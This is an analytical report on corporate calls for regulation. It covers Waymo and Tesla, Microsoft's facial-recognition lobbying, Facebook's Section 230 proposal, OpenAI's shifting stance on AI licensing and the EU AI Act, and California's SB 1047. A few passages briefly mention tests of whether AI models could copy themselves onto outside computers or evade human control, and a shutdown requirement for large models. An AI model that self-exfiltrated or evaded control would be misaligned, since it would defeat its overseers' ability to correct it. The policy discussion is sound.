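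In January Waymo told the commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area that day and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they needed outside help to proceed. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Waymo had to retrieve the others, at most about 64, by hand. It warned that the total included stops for other reasons, such as congestion. Waymo had first claimed that the figures were confidential. It released them "voluntarily" but kept that claim for its regular reports. It also told the commission that the incident raised no safety issue that the proceeding should address.

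In its February reply, Tesla (2026) said that the stoppages raised "important questions relating to fleet reliability" and that its own cars had completed every ride that day. Each of those cars had a driver, so this is weak evidence of how a driverless Tesla would have performed. Tesla also recommended that remote operators be based in the United States and said it already required this of its own operators, but it did not ask for a rule.

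Both firms publish safety records that favour them. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven using its driver-assistance technology, against a national average of one every 702,000 miles. Electrek notes that critics object to comparing mainly highway miles with an average for all roads, since highways have fewer crashes per mile. The figure also covers the system and an attentive driver together, so it cannot show how the system would perform alone.

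Waymo's record is better evidence, because its cars have no one at the wheel. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) cites Waymo's October 2025 report of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and no deaths. A later Waymo analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covered more than 270 million miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes of any severity. Waymo told the Senate's commerce committee that it had worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on its first 25 million miles, and that its system had done better than human-driven vehicles.

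Waymo chooses what to publish, however, and according to Electrek the company once sued California to keep crash details secret and won the right to withhold some of them. Its support for more reporting by Tesla is hard to reconcile with its resistance to publishing data on its own stoppages. Even so, a firm that publishes detailed crash data risks embarrassment if the numbers worsen, so the practice is a modestly credible signal.

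### The freeway restriction of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 California's motor-vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway-patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department found that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones even after the company had made corrections. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), and lasts until Waymo fixes the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

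A driverless car can have a good average safety record and still be dangerous in one setting, and crash totals would not reveal the weakness until someone was hurt. Waymo emphasised, correctly, that the Highway 101 incident had caused no collision or injury, but a power to act before harm is meant for such cases. The state's power to restrict an existing permit did help, whereas the second attestation that Waymo had opposed probably would not have, because 30 days of ordinary freeway driving might include no closed lanes.

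Waymo said it was working with the department to resume freeway service. It also stopped using freeways everywhere else, although California's order applied only within the state. It had been using them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second halt of the year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Ten years earlier, Uber had responded to a California order by moving its cars to Arizona, whereas Waymo took its cars off Arizona's freeways too. Waymo lost business in three markets where no regulator had ordered a pause, but a crash in one of them days after California's warning would have hurt it far more.

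## Microsoft on facial recognition and Facebook on platform immunity, 2018 to 2021

Microsoft and Facebook asked for rules where hardly any existed, and each supplied an outline, whereas Waymo and Tesla were answering a regulator that already had rules. Facebook's proposal never became law, but Washington State passed a law that followed much of Microsoft's outline, so an analyst can compare that law's clauses with what Microsoft was already doing.

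### Microsoft's calls for a law

In June 2018 critics attacked Microsoft's contract with the federal immigration agency ICE because a company blog post had said the agency might use facial recognition. Microsoft replied that the contract covered email and document services. A month later its president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to regulate facial recognition, beginning with a bipartisan expert commission. Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018) argued that elected governments should regulate companies, rather than companies regulating governments, and that one firm's restraint would achieve little while its competitors kept selling the technology. Smith cited car safety rules, which carmakers resisted for decades before the public came to value them.

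By December 2018 Microsoft no longer wanted to wait for a commission. Its *Facial recognition* listed clauses for governments to start adopting in 2019. Vendors would have to explain their software's limits and let outsiders test it. People would have to review decisions that could seriously harm someone. Police would need a court order to use the technology to follow a particular person through public places, except in an emergency. Shops would have to post a notice, and anyone who walked in past it would count as having consented. The consent clause plainly suited Microsoft, which was helping stores use the technology. Smith admitted that consumer groups would want a stricter rule and that European law already had one.

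In the same post, Microsoft announced six principles for its own work, which it would put into practice by the end of March 2019. They covered much the same ground as the proposed law, so Microsoft was largely asking lawmakers to apply its own policy to everyone. The principles were softer on customers than the law, since Microsoft would only "encourage" them to keep humans in control and obtain consent. In its reply, *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build one* (2018), the ACLU of Washington agreed with Smith about the dangers but not the remedy.

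### The rival bills of 2019

In 2019, Washington state legislators considered two competing bills that covered facial recognition. Microsoft backed the Washington Privacy Act, a data-protection bill that would also have required vendors to open their facial recognition to independent tests. The ACLU had drafted the other, HB 1654, which would have barred state and local agencies from using the technology until they met conditions that included evidence of equal accuracy across skin colours, genders and ages. Microsoft lobbied against HB 1654, and one of its attorneys told a committee that the bill would block good uses, according to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*, which summarises reporting by Wired.

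Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019) lists Microsoft's witness, Natasha Crampton, under "Other" rather than "Opposed", so a researcher who collected positions from such lists would have missed Microsoft's opposition. The committee replaced the moratorium with a requirement to follow the state's existing rules on biometric data, though it kept some limits on monitoring public spaces. The report doesn't show whose arguments persuaded the committee.

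The Privacy Act passed the Senate by 46 votes to 1, but the House never voted on it. Microsoft's *Our support for meaningful privacy protection through the Washington Privacy Act* (2019) complained that House alternatives would have effectively banned many uses of facial recognition, even in response to an imminent terrorist threat. The company wanted legislators to set a minimum standard and raise it over time. It wrote that "any law is only as strong as its enforcement" and praised the bill for letting the state attorney general seek up to $7,500 for each violation.

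### The sponsor and the draft

In January 2020 Senator Joe Nguyen introduced Senate Bill 6280, which covered facial recognition by state and local agencies. Nguyen also worked for Microsoft, as Smith mentioned when he publicly thanked him. Quartz reported that a Microsoft employee wrote the law. That fairly describes Nguyen's role as sponsor but overstates his part in the final text, because nine other senators co-sponsored the bill and the House forced changes to it. Washington's legislature is part-time, and many members have other jobs. Nguyen's job created a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that Microsoft dictated the wording.

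There is better evidence that Microsoft helped draft the bill. Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* relays Wall Street Journal reporting that a Microsoft lobbyist was giving a draft to lawmakers in Hawaii in late 2019, before Nguyen introduced the bill. Bills with matching text also appeared in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota. GM's driverless-car language had spread in the same way, though Microsoft, unlike GM, had announced that it would pursue the subject in selected states.

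The House rewrote the bill, and the Senate refused the changes. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) lists the House's additions. The table compares the Senate and House versions with the final law and with Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2856* (2020), a rival proposal for a moratorium.

| | Senate version | House version | Final law | Moratorium bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
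| Approval before an agency may use the technology | None | A council or similar body must approve | None, but the agency must notify that body | No use until July 2023 |
| Surveillance that needs a warrant, emergencies aside | Ongoing surveillance | Any surveillance | Ongoing surveillance, live identification and persistent tracking | Not applicable |
| Right to sue | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Private firms | Not covered | Testing, notice, consent and human review | Not covered | No use in public places until July 2023 |

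The final version passed on 12 March 2020, by 53 votes to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate. Debra Entenman, who had sponsored the moratorium bill, called it "a sensible compromise" in the Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*. Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March but vetoed a task force on the technology's dangers because the budget had no money for it.

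### The clauses and Microsoft's practice

*Facial Recognition*, the Washington State Legislature's statute, requires agencies to make their vendors provide a technical means of independently testing accuracy across groups such as races and age bands. This is usually an application programming interface (API), which lets another program submit photographs and receive results. Microsoft's December 2018 outline had suggested an API for any firm offering facial recognition over the internet. The company said then that its algorithms ranked at or near the top of 127 in a federal test, and that some other firms were less willing to let outsiders test theirs.

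The clause therefore put little burden on Microsoft and more on some rivals. Amazon had asked for a change to the testing requirement in the 2019 bill, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Advocates For Washington State AI Regulation Bill* (2019). At a 2020 hearing, an opponent said the clause was unfair to small developers, whose software was built for governments and not available to the public. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) records a request that these developers be allowed to rely on the federal tests instead, which the final law did not allow. But buyers can't judge bias without tests, and outside researchers had already embarrassed Microsoft with the 2018 "Gender Shades" study, which Smith cited. It found that Microsoft's own software had high error rates for darker-skinned women.

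The vendor keeps a good deal of control over the tests. It chooses the technical means of testing, need not disclose proprietary data, and can demand the testers' data and methods. If a test finds unfair differences, the vendor has 90 days to carry out a plan to reduce them, but nobody has to approve the plan. The exception for proprietary data may not have been Microsoft's idea. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 6280* (2020) records a request for it from the witnesses listed as "Other", a representative of the state's prosecutors and a lobbyist for Axon, which makes police body cameras.

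Microsoft also already advised its customers to use human review, and the law required them to do so. When an agency uses facial recognition in decisions on matters such as housing, jobs or health care, a trained person with the authority to change the decision must review it. The ACLU of Washington objected that people tend to defer to computers, and that the clause implicitly accepted the use of face scans to deny someone food or water. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies human oversight at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quartz that human review "doesn't provide you any guarantees" by itself, because it depends on the reviewers' time and training. The law requires training but sets no minimum time for a review and no standard for comparing faces.

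Agencies, not vendors, must write the accountability reports. Before using the technology, an agency must publish a report covering its purpose, its data policy, the software's false match rate and the likely effects on civil liberties, and hold three community meetings. The vendor must disclose complaints of bias. An agency with a contract in force on 1 July 2021 does not have to report until it renews or extends the contract. The House version would have suspended existing systems until they complied.

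The law required warrants in more situations than Microsoft had proposed, covering live identification and persistent tracking as well as ongoing surveillance of specified people. It did not require one for the ordinary police practice of comparing a crime scene photograph with a database, although a match cannot be the only ground for probable cause. House Democrats wrongly suggested in their announcement that police would need a warrant or court order for any use outside emergencies. The ACLU exaggerated in the other direction when it said that agencies could scan whole crowds at stadiums without restriction. Identifying people live would normally require a warrant, but an agency could run a recording through the software later.

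The statute has no penalties and no right to sue. *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law*, from the law firm Akin Gump, notes that an agency faces no consequences for responding inadequately to public comments or test results. Smith's long account of the law for Microsoft, *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* (2020), did not mention this, though the company had stressed enforcement a year earlier. The public record does not show whether Microsoft asked senators to remove the right to sue.

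Smith's post openly presented the law as an alternative to bans such as those in San Francisco and Oakland. Both in public and in its lobbying, Microsoft wanted rules for the technology and opposed even a temporary halt to its use. In the company's defence, it asked for legislation before the Washington moratorium bills existed, and the statute does not prevent cities and counties from adopting stricter rules. In June 2021, a month before the law took effect, King County, where Microsoft has its headquarters, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition. The state was still explaining its law to agencies in November 2023 (Washington State, 2023).

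### The refusal to sell to police

On 11 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith said that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". IBM had just left the business, and Amazon had announced a one-year pause the day before (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

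The pledge cost Microsoft little at first, because the company had no US police departments as customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Smith attributed this to the company's principles. If so, the main sacrifice came earlier, when Microsoft turned down sales. It had said in July 2018 that it was refusing some requests on human-rights grounds, but it did not name the customers or the sums, so outsiders couldn't measure what it gave up. The pledge also left out federal agencies. Emails that the ACLU published later in the month of the pledge showed that Microsoft had tried to interest the Drug Enforcement Administration in the technology.

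The condition in Microsoft's pledge was vague enough for the company to decide for itself when a law met it. But the pledge applied even in Washington State, whose new law Smith had called an important model ten weeks earlier. If Microsoft had backed that law only to open a police market, it would have had little reason to stay out of the market before the law took effect. By June, however, the public mood had changed, and selling to police had become bad publicity.

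Smith also said Congress had to act because less scrupulous companies would take over the market if responsible ones left it (Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police*). That is a sound argument for legislation, which would also protect a firm that has stopped selling from rivals that haven't. Congress had passed no such law by the start of 2026. The pledge cost Microsoft more as other vendors kept selling, and in 2024 the company extended it by barring American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Because Microsoft kept to the pledge, an announcement that had cost it nothing became a moderately costly signal. In 2023, Microsoft asked for government licensing of advanced AI, a market where it had much more to sell.

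### Facebook's proposal on immunity

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, was asking for changes to a protection it already had under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Someone defamed by a letter in a newspaper can sue the newspaper, but Section 230 generally prevents such suits against a website over what its users post. The exceptions include federal crimes, copyright and, since 2018, some sex trafficking claims.

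In March 2019, a gunman used Facebook to broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Two weeks later, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called in the Washington Post for new internet rules in four areas: harmful content, elections, privacy and the right to move one's data between services. He suggested that outside bodies set standards for harmful content and measure companies against them. He also wanted every major service to publish quarterly figures on its removal of such content, and pointed out that Facebook already published similar reports.

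Zuckerberg was more specific in written testimony to a House committee in March 2021. He proposed that platforms keep their immunity for unlawful posts only if they could show that they had adequate systems for finding and removing such posts. A platform would not lose its immunity because its system missed a particular post. A third party would define an adequate system in proportion to the platform's size, and the definition would exclude unrelated matters such as encryption and privacy.

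Facebook already had such systems. It said that about 35,000 people worked on safety and security, and that its software found some 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user had reported it. The second figure excludes hate speech that Facebook never removed. In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal estimates that automated removals accounted for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on the platform. Much hate speech is lawful in the United States, but the gap between the figures shows how much a judgment that a platform's systems were "adequate" would depend on who defined the term and which measure they chose.

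A small platform could meet part of the requirement cheaply. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which recognises known images of child sexual abuse, is free to qualifying organisations, and Facebook had released similar tools in 2019. Other systems are expensive to build. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID, which finds copyrighted material on YouTube. No matching tool can reliably tell whether a new post is libellous, because that depends on whether it is true.

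Lawsuits could cost platforms more than software. Section 230 lets judges dismiss most suits over users' posts early. Under Facebook's proposal, a plaintiff could argue that a platform's systems were inadequate, and the court might need internal documents and expert witnesses to decide. Facebook could afford such a case much more easily than a new competitor could. Adjusting the standard to a platform's size would help, but a small firm might still have to prove in court that its system met the adjusted standard.

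The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued for these reasons that the change would strengthen Facebook's dominance. Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, told the same hearing that separating large platforms from small ones would be hard. In Facebook's defence, the proposal would have given up an unconditional protection that the company valued, and Zuckerberg himself had raised the problem of small platforms. But legislators were already considering harsher changes. Both Donald Trump and Joe Biden had called for repealing Section 230, and a Senate bill, the EARN IT Act, would have exposed platforms to more lawsuits over child-abuse material. The bill's critics feared that courts would treat encryption as evidence against a platform. Facebook was planning to encrypt its messaging services end to end, so the exclusion of encryption was the clause that best fitted its own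 plans, though privacy groups also wanted encryption protected.

Congress did not adopt the proposal. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which Meta supported, was much narrower. It requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, and it left Section 230 unchanged. The European Union took a different approach in its Digital Services Act of 2022, under which a host keeps its immunity if it acts once it knows about illegal content. The heaviest duties, including risk assessments and outside audits, fall only on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include Facebook.

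In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and limited much of its automated enforcement to illegal content and the most serious violations of its rules. In 2019 Zuckerberg had asked for standards on harmful content generally, but the condition he proposed for immunity in 2021 covered only unlawful content. Under that condition, Meta could have made these cuts without risking its immunity.

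## Calls for AI licensing and what followed, 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that companies like his should need a licence for their most powerful models. Nine days later Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, endorsed the idea and published a longer version. Congress enacted neither proposal. By 2025 OpenAI was asking the White House for a voluntary arrangement instead. Judging what OpenAI meant in 2023 requires looking at how it treated actual legal texts before and after.

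### Altman's proposal

According to a rough record of the hearing (Hendrix 2023, in *Transcript*), Altman suggested that the government combine licensing and testing for AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself onto outside computers.

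Altman wanted to license systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not the models of the day. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to train a model, but he preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. Small companies, researchers and open-source projects, which let anyone download and modify their models, would face lighter rules.

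OpenAI was already doing some of this. Altman said it had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, then its newest model, and had brought in outside experts. He also accepted an agency that could withdraw licences, which would have been a much heavier burden. But he did not say how strict the tests should be, how long the agency could take, or whether a federal licence would displace state laws. He said he held no shares in OpenAI, which makes personal profit a less likely motive but doesn't rule out the company's interest.

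### Licences for models and data centres

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) was more specific. A developer would need a licence to train or deploy a "highly capable" model, and would have to notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the risks, let outside experts test the model and monitor it after release. Operators of data centres running such models would need their own licence, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and possibly export controls. Microsoft argued that a regulator could enforce the rules more effectively at the data centres, because training an advanced model takes a lot of specialised equipment. Operators might also have to report any customer whose computing use looked like a large training run.

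Microsoft ran such data centres, including one in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced chips that it had built for OpenAI alone. The second licence would therefore have given a government regulator oversight of one of its main businesses, which makes the proposal more burdensome than Altman's. This licence was also the part of the proposal most likely to hold back smaller cloud companies. Microsoft anticipated this objection and wrote that a licensed operator would not have to be a large cloud provider, and that developers could build and license their own facilities.

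In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, published an outline for a law that included licensing. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) welcomed the outline and noted that it embraced many of the company's principles.

Google, IBM and Meta took different positions. A week before Microsoft's paper, Google had recommended that governments direct existing regulators "to update existing oversight and enforcement regimes" to cover AI. Microsoft quoted this approvingly, because it also wanted existing law to govern the uses of AI and proposed licences only for the underlying models and data centres. Google's recommendation is therefore compatible with licensing, but isn't an endorsement of it.

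IBM's witness at the May hearing, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and not for the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she replied, "I don't think so". On licences she said "some of them potentially, yes". When Senator Cory Booker questioned her later, she agreed that Congress could also work towards a specialised agency. Her main argument was that existing regulators could act on present harms without waiting for a new body. IBM sold AI to other businesses and had no consumer chatbot, so a licence aimed at the most powerful general models was of less use to it than to OpenAI. But delay is a real drawback of creating an agency, whatever IBM's interests.

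Meta didn't testify, but its views are clearer from its efforts to change Europe's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute records that Meta opposed strict duties on general-purpose AI and sought an exemption for open-source systems. According to Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an opinion piece by a supporter of AI safety rules, Meta also sent policymakers a 134-page document of suggested changes to the Act. Meta let people download its models, so a government that revoked a model's licence could not take back the copies.

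### Small and open developers

At the hearing, the psychologist and AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus warned that regulatory capture could mean "we just keep out the little players". He didn't oppose licensing, and wanted companies to prove that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it widely, as drug companies must. Blumenthal also worried that rules could "enable the big guys to get bigger", and said that companies would outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientists.

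Altman had raised the same danger just before Marcus did, and said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. When Booker asked about concentration, Altman replied that only a small number of companies would be able to make the most advanced models, which had dangers but also meant there would be fewer companies to watch. The safety argument is sound, but OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a market with few competitors.

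How far licensing would hurt small developers depends on the threshold. Few small companies would reach one set at an amount of computing that costs tens of millions of dollars. But as methods improve, models trained with less computing gain the same abilities. Microsoft acknowledged this in its paper, calling computing an imperfect measure that was unlikely to last. Lawmakers would then have to lower the threshold, which would bring in smaller developers, or leave some dangerous models unlicensed. Under Altman's preferred test, a small company would also need a licence if its model could help create a biological weapon.

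Open-source developers would have had a harder time under Microsoft's plan than under Altman's. Microsoft wanted highly capable models to run only in licensed data centres, with monitoring after release. A developer that published such a model for anyone to download could not meet either condition. Some people would consider that a reason for the rule, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public. The rule would also have protected companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold access to models they kept on their own computers.

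### Why a call without a text is weak evidence

Like other public calls for regulation, a call for licensing in 2023 could have come from companies with quite different aims, including one that expected Congress to do nothing and so saw no risk in asking. Senator Chris Coons said at the hearing that Congress had still not passed a privacy law, although the industry had been asking for one.

A call for AI licensing can leave most of the details open. An agency might have to answer an application within two weeks, or it might take two years. A licensing threshold set above every existing model costs nobody anything until someone builds a more powerful one. Until a proposal specifies details like these, an analyst can't work out who would bear the cost, and so can't treat support for it as a costly signal.

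The lack of a draft bill also makes the call weak evidence of bad faith. Altman had asked for lighter treatment of small developers, and there was no draft to show whether he would have kept his word. He later dropped the idea, but that does not prove he never meant it. He would have given better evidence either way by backing a bill with a numerical threshold, a deadline for decisions and penalties. OpenAI could also have given an outside body the power to stop a release. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 for the ability to evade human control, but OpenAI kept the decision to release it.

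### OpenAI's requests on the European AI Act

OpenAI had already commented on a draft law, the European Union's AI Act. The draft's strictest requirements short of a ban applied to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and included transparency, traceability and human oversight. Legislators were debating whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk too.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME five weeks after Altman's testimony, drew on records obtained through freedom-of-information requests. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they were worried about more systems being classed as high-risk by default. A Commission source said the company did not explain at the meeting what good regulation would look like. In September OpenAI sent a seven-page paper, which TIME published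 in full.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, but conceded that people could use it in high-risk ways. It was concerned that the draft might "inadvertently" cause all its general-purpose systems to be "captured by default". The draft exempted a provider that forbade high-risk uses in its instructions, but removed the exemption if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that companies would then be better off not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting any provider that forbade high-risk uses, periodically checked for misuse and took "reasonable mitigation measures".

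The objection is fair, because a rule shouldn't punish a company for studying its own risks. But the replacement also matched OpenAI's existing practice. The company offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, so it could review customers and cut off anyone who abused the system. A developer that gave its model away could not control its use this way. The word "reasonable" would also have left the provider a lot of discretion.

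OpenAI also wanted companies to be able to change a system for safety reasons without a new assessment, as long as they withdrew any change that caused harm. It supported a faster process for adding uses to the high-risk list and removing them, which a company that only wanted to freeze the rules would have had little reason to support. The table compares three of its requests with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

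| Subject | OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Final act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Not high-risk if the provider forbids high-risk uses, checks for misuse and takes reasonable precautions | A separate category with its own duties, which are heavier for the most powerful models |
| Generated text, images and sound | Labelling rules instead of the high-risk class | Labelling rules |
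| AI in hiring and education | High-risk only if it has a material impact on a person's opportunities | Not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision |

The last row shows the closest match in wording, as a comparison with the European Commission's *Article 6* confirms. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains that providers must mark synthetic material as artificial. In 2023, after the European Parliament approved a version without the amendment on generated content, Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME, "They got what they asked for."

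It is much harder to show that OpenAI's paper caused any of this. Google and Microsoft had made the same argument about general-purpose AI. So did a group of industry associations in the month OpenAI sent its paper, according to BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022). The American government joined them a month later, warning that risk-management duties on all providers of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", as quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

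The final act also gave OpenAI duties that it had not requested in its paper. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such training cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were affected. These companies must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents, according to *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, a guide from Callaghan Innovation, New Zealand's innovation agency. The classification rules took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. Altman had described a similar system to the Senate, with a computing threshold and required tests for the few companies above it, but his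 version included a licence. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had supported the separate category.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety practices but refused to let legislators make them a minimum standard. He was partly right. OpenAI offered to write some of its practices into the law, but as conditions for avoiding the high-risk class rather than as duties for everyone.

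The paper and the testimony don't plainly contradict each other. OpenAI wrote the paper before releasing ChatGPT and argued in it against strict rules for GPT-3, whereas Altman wanted licences for much more powerful systems that did not yet exist. About a week after the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the warning within days. That remark is harder to reconcile with his testimony. Because he was reacting to a law that legislators were close to passing, it is also better evidence than the testimony of how OpenAI regarded binding rules on its current products.

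### The submissions of 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing on competition with China. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that American AI should not be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation, and that most of the senators were friendly. When Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked about a European-style system of prior approval, Altman said it would be disastrous. Two years earlier he had asked for tests that a model must pass before anyone could deploy it, which is a form of prior approval. Cruz's question was leading, and it described the European system loosely, since the AI Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Altman still asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

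OpenAI had put its position in writing two months earlier. In January, President Donald Trump had revoked the previous administration's order on AI safeguards, and the White House then invited advice on an "AI Action Plan". The law professor Abiri (2025) quotes the replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which criticizes the argument that countries must give up safety rules to win an AI race. In its reply, OpenAI proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between the federal government and companies. It said state laws could impose "burdensome compliance requirements" and a patchwork of rules would slow innovation.

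OpenAI supported preemption of state AI laws that year, according to the Future of Life Institute. Combined with a voluntary federal scheme, preemption would have left companies with no binding AI-specific rules, state or federal, on the matters it covered. OpenAI had already preferred federal to state regulation in 2023, when Altman proposed a federal agency, but the federal system it supported then was mandatory.

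Google asked for a single national framework with "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models", meaning the most advanced ones. It had shown no support for a licence in 2023, so its submission was much less of a reversal than OpenAI's.

Anthropic used similar language about American leadership and warned that China was building powerful AI with military uses. It asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". Abiri treats this as a plea for regulatory relief, although the passage he quotes mentions neither safety rules nor state laws. Anthropic also wanted federal agencies to be able to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system". Such testing would show the government what a model could do without necessarily giving it the power to stop a release.

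The companies disagreed most clearly over state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lobbied against the ban. Google, Meta and OpenAI supported federal preemption that year. The president backed the ban, so a company that only wanted to please the new administration would not have opposed it.

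### Explanations for OpenAI's change

Licensing may have stopped serving OpenAI's commercial interests. In 2023 the company had a lead and could have met demanding tests more easily than most rivals. By 2025 competitors were closer, and Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. An American licensing requirement would have applied to OpenAI but not to Chinese laboratories. But an established company could still gain from a rule that burdened American startups, so commercial interest would explain continued support for licensing almost as well as it explains the change in OpenAI's position.

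The change of government better explains the timing and tone. In 2023 senators were interested in licensing, and Graham called for an agency that could revoke licences. In 2025 Cruz warned against European-style regulation, and the White House had asked for advice on securing American dominance. OpenAI had little reason to expect that White House to support mandatory licensing, so its voluntary proposal may reflect what it thought it could get rather than what it wanted. The change of government doesn't explain everything, though. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and Anthropic's stand on state laws shows that an AI company could still disagree with the administration.

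AI executives were already raising competition with China in 2023. When Senator Peter Welch asked what dangers a new agency might bring, Altman's first answer was that it could slow American companies and let China move ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress two months later that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. The argument is strongest against slow approvals and much weaker against duties such as incident reporting, which need not delay a release. Abiri also objects that if a lead lasts only months, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to get one.

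Altman may also have changed his mind about risk. But by his reasoning in 2023, the case for licensing should have grown stronger as models became more powerful. In the parts of its submission that Abiri quotes, OpenAI argues from economic competition and national security, and doesn't claim that advanced models had turned out safer than expected. The most charitable reading is that Altman had come to see a Chinese lead as more dangerous than releasing American models without approval. He could have sincerely believed that, but a company that wanted fewer rules would have made the same argument.

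OpenAI's positions on specific legal proposals changed less than its public statements. In 2022 it resisted strict duties on its existing products and cited its own practices as grounds for an exemption. In 2024 it opposed a state safety bill, and in 2025 it asked for a voluntary federal scheme. The main exception is its support for a separate category in the AI Act, which came with binding duties. But OpenAI was choosing between that category and the high-risk class, so its support doesn't show that it would have wanted binding duties if the Act had not been coming.

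## State AI safety bills, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI called for licensing in 2023 but offered no bill that outsiders could compare with its position. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have put binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. The bill made the leading AI companies take positions on specific clauses. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a much lighter bill by Wiener, and New York and Illinois adopted similar laws. Anthropic worked on both California bills, and its letters about SB 1047 discuss the text clause by clause.

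### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. In mid-2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described such models as "not yet known to exist", so the companies were arguing about future products. As the bill stood that summer, it would have:

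- required developers to adopt a safety and security protocol before training a model, and to be able to shut the model down;
- required them to assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage;
- required outside audits;
- created a Frontier Model Division in the state government to write guidance and review developers' yearly certifications;
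- required operators of large computing clusters to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model;
- protected workers who reported dangers or violations;
- let the state sue for large penalties before any harm had occurred.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the certifications among the division's business. A developer could release a model without waiting for the state's approval, so the certifications were not a licence, but the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release.

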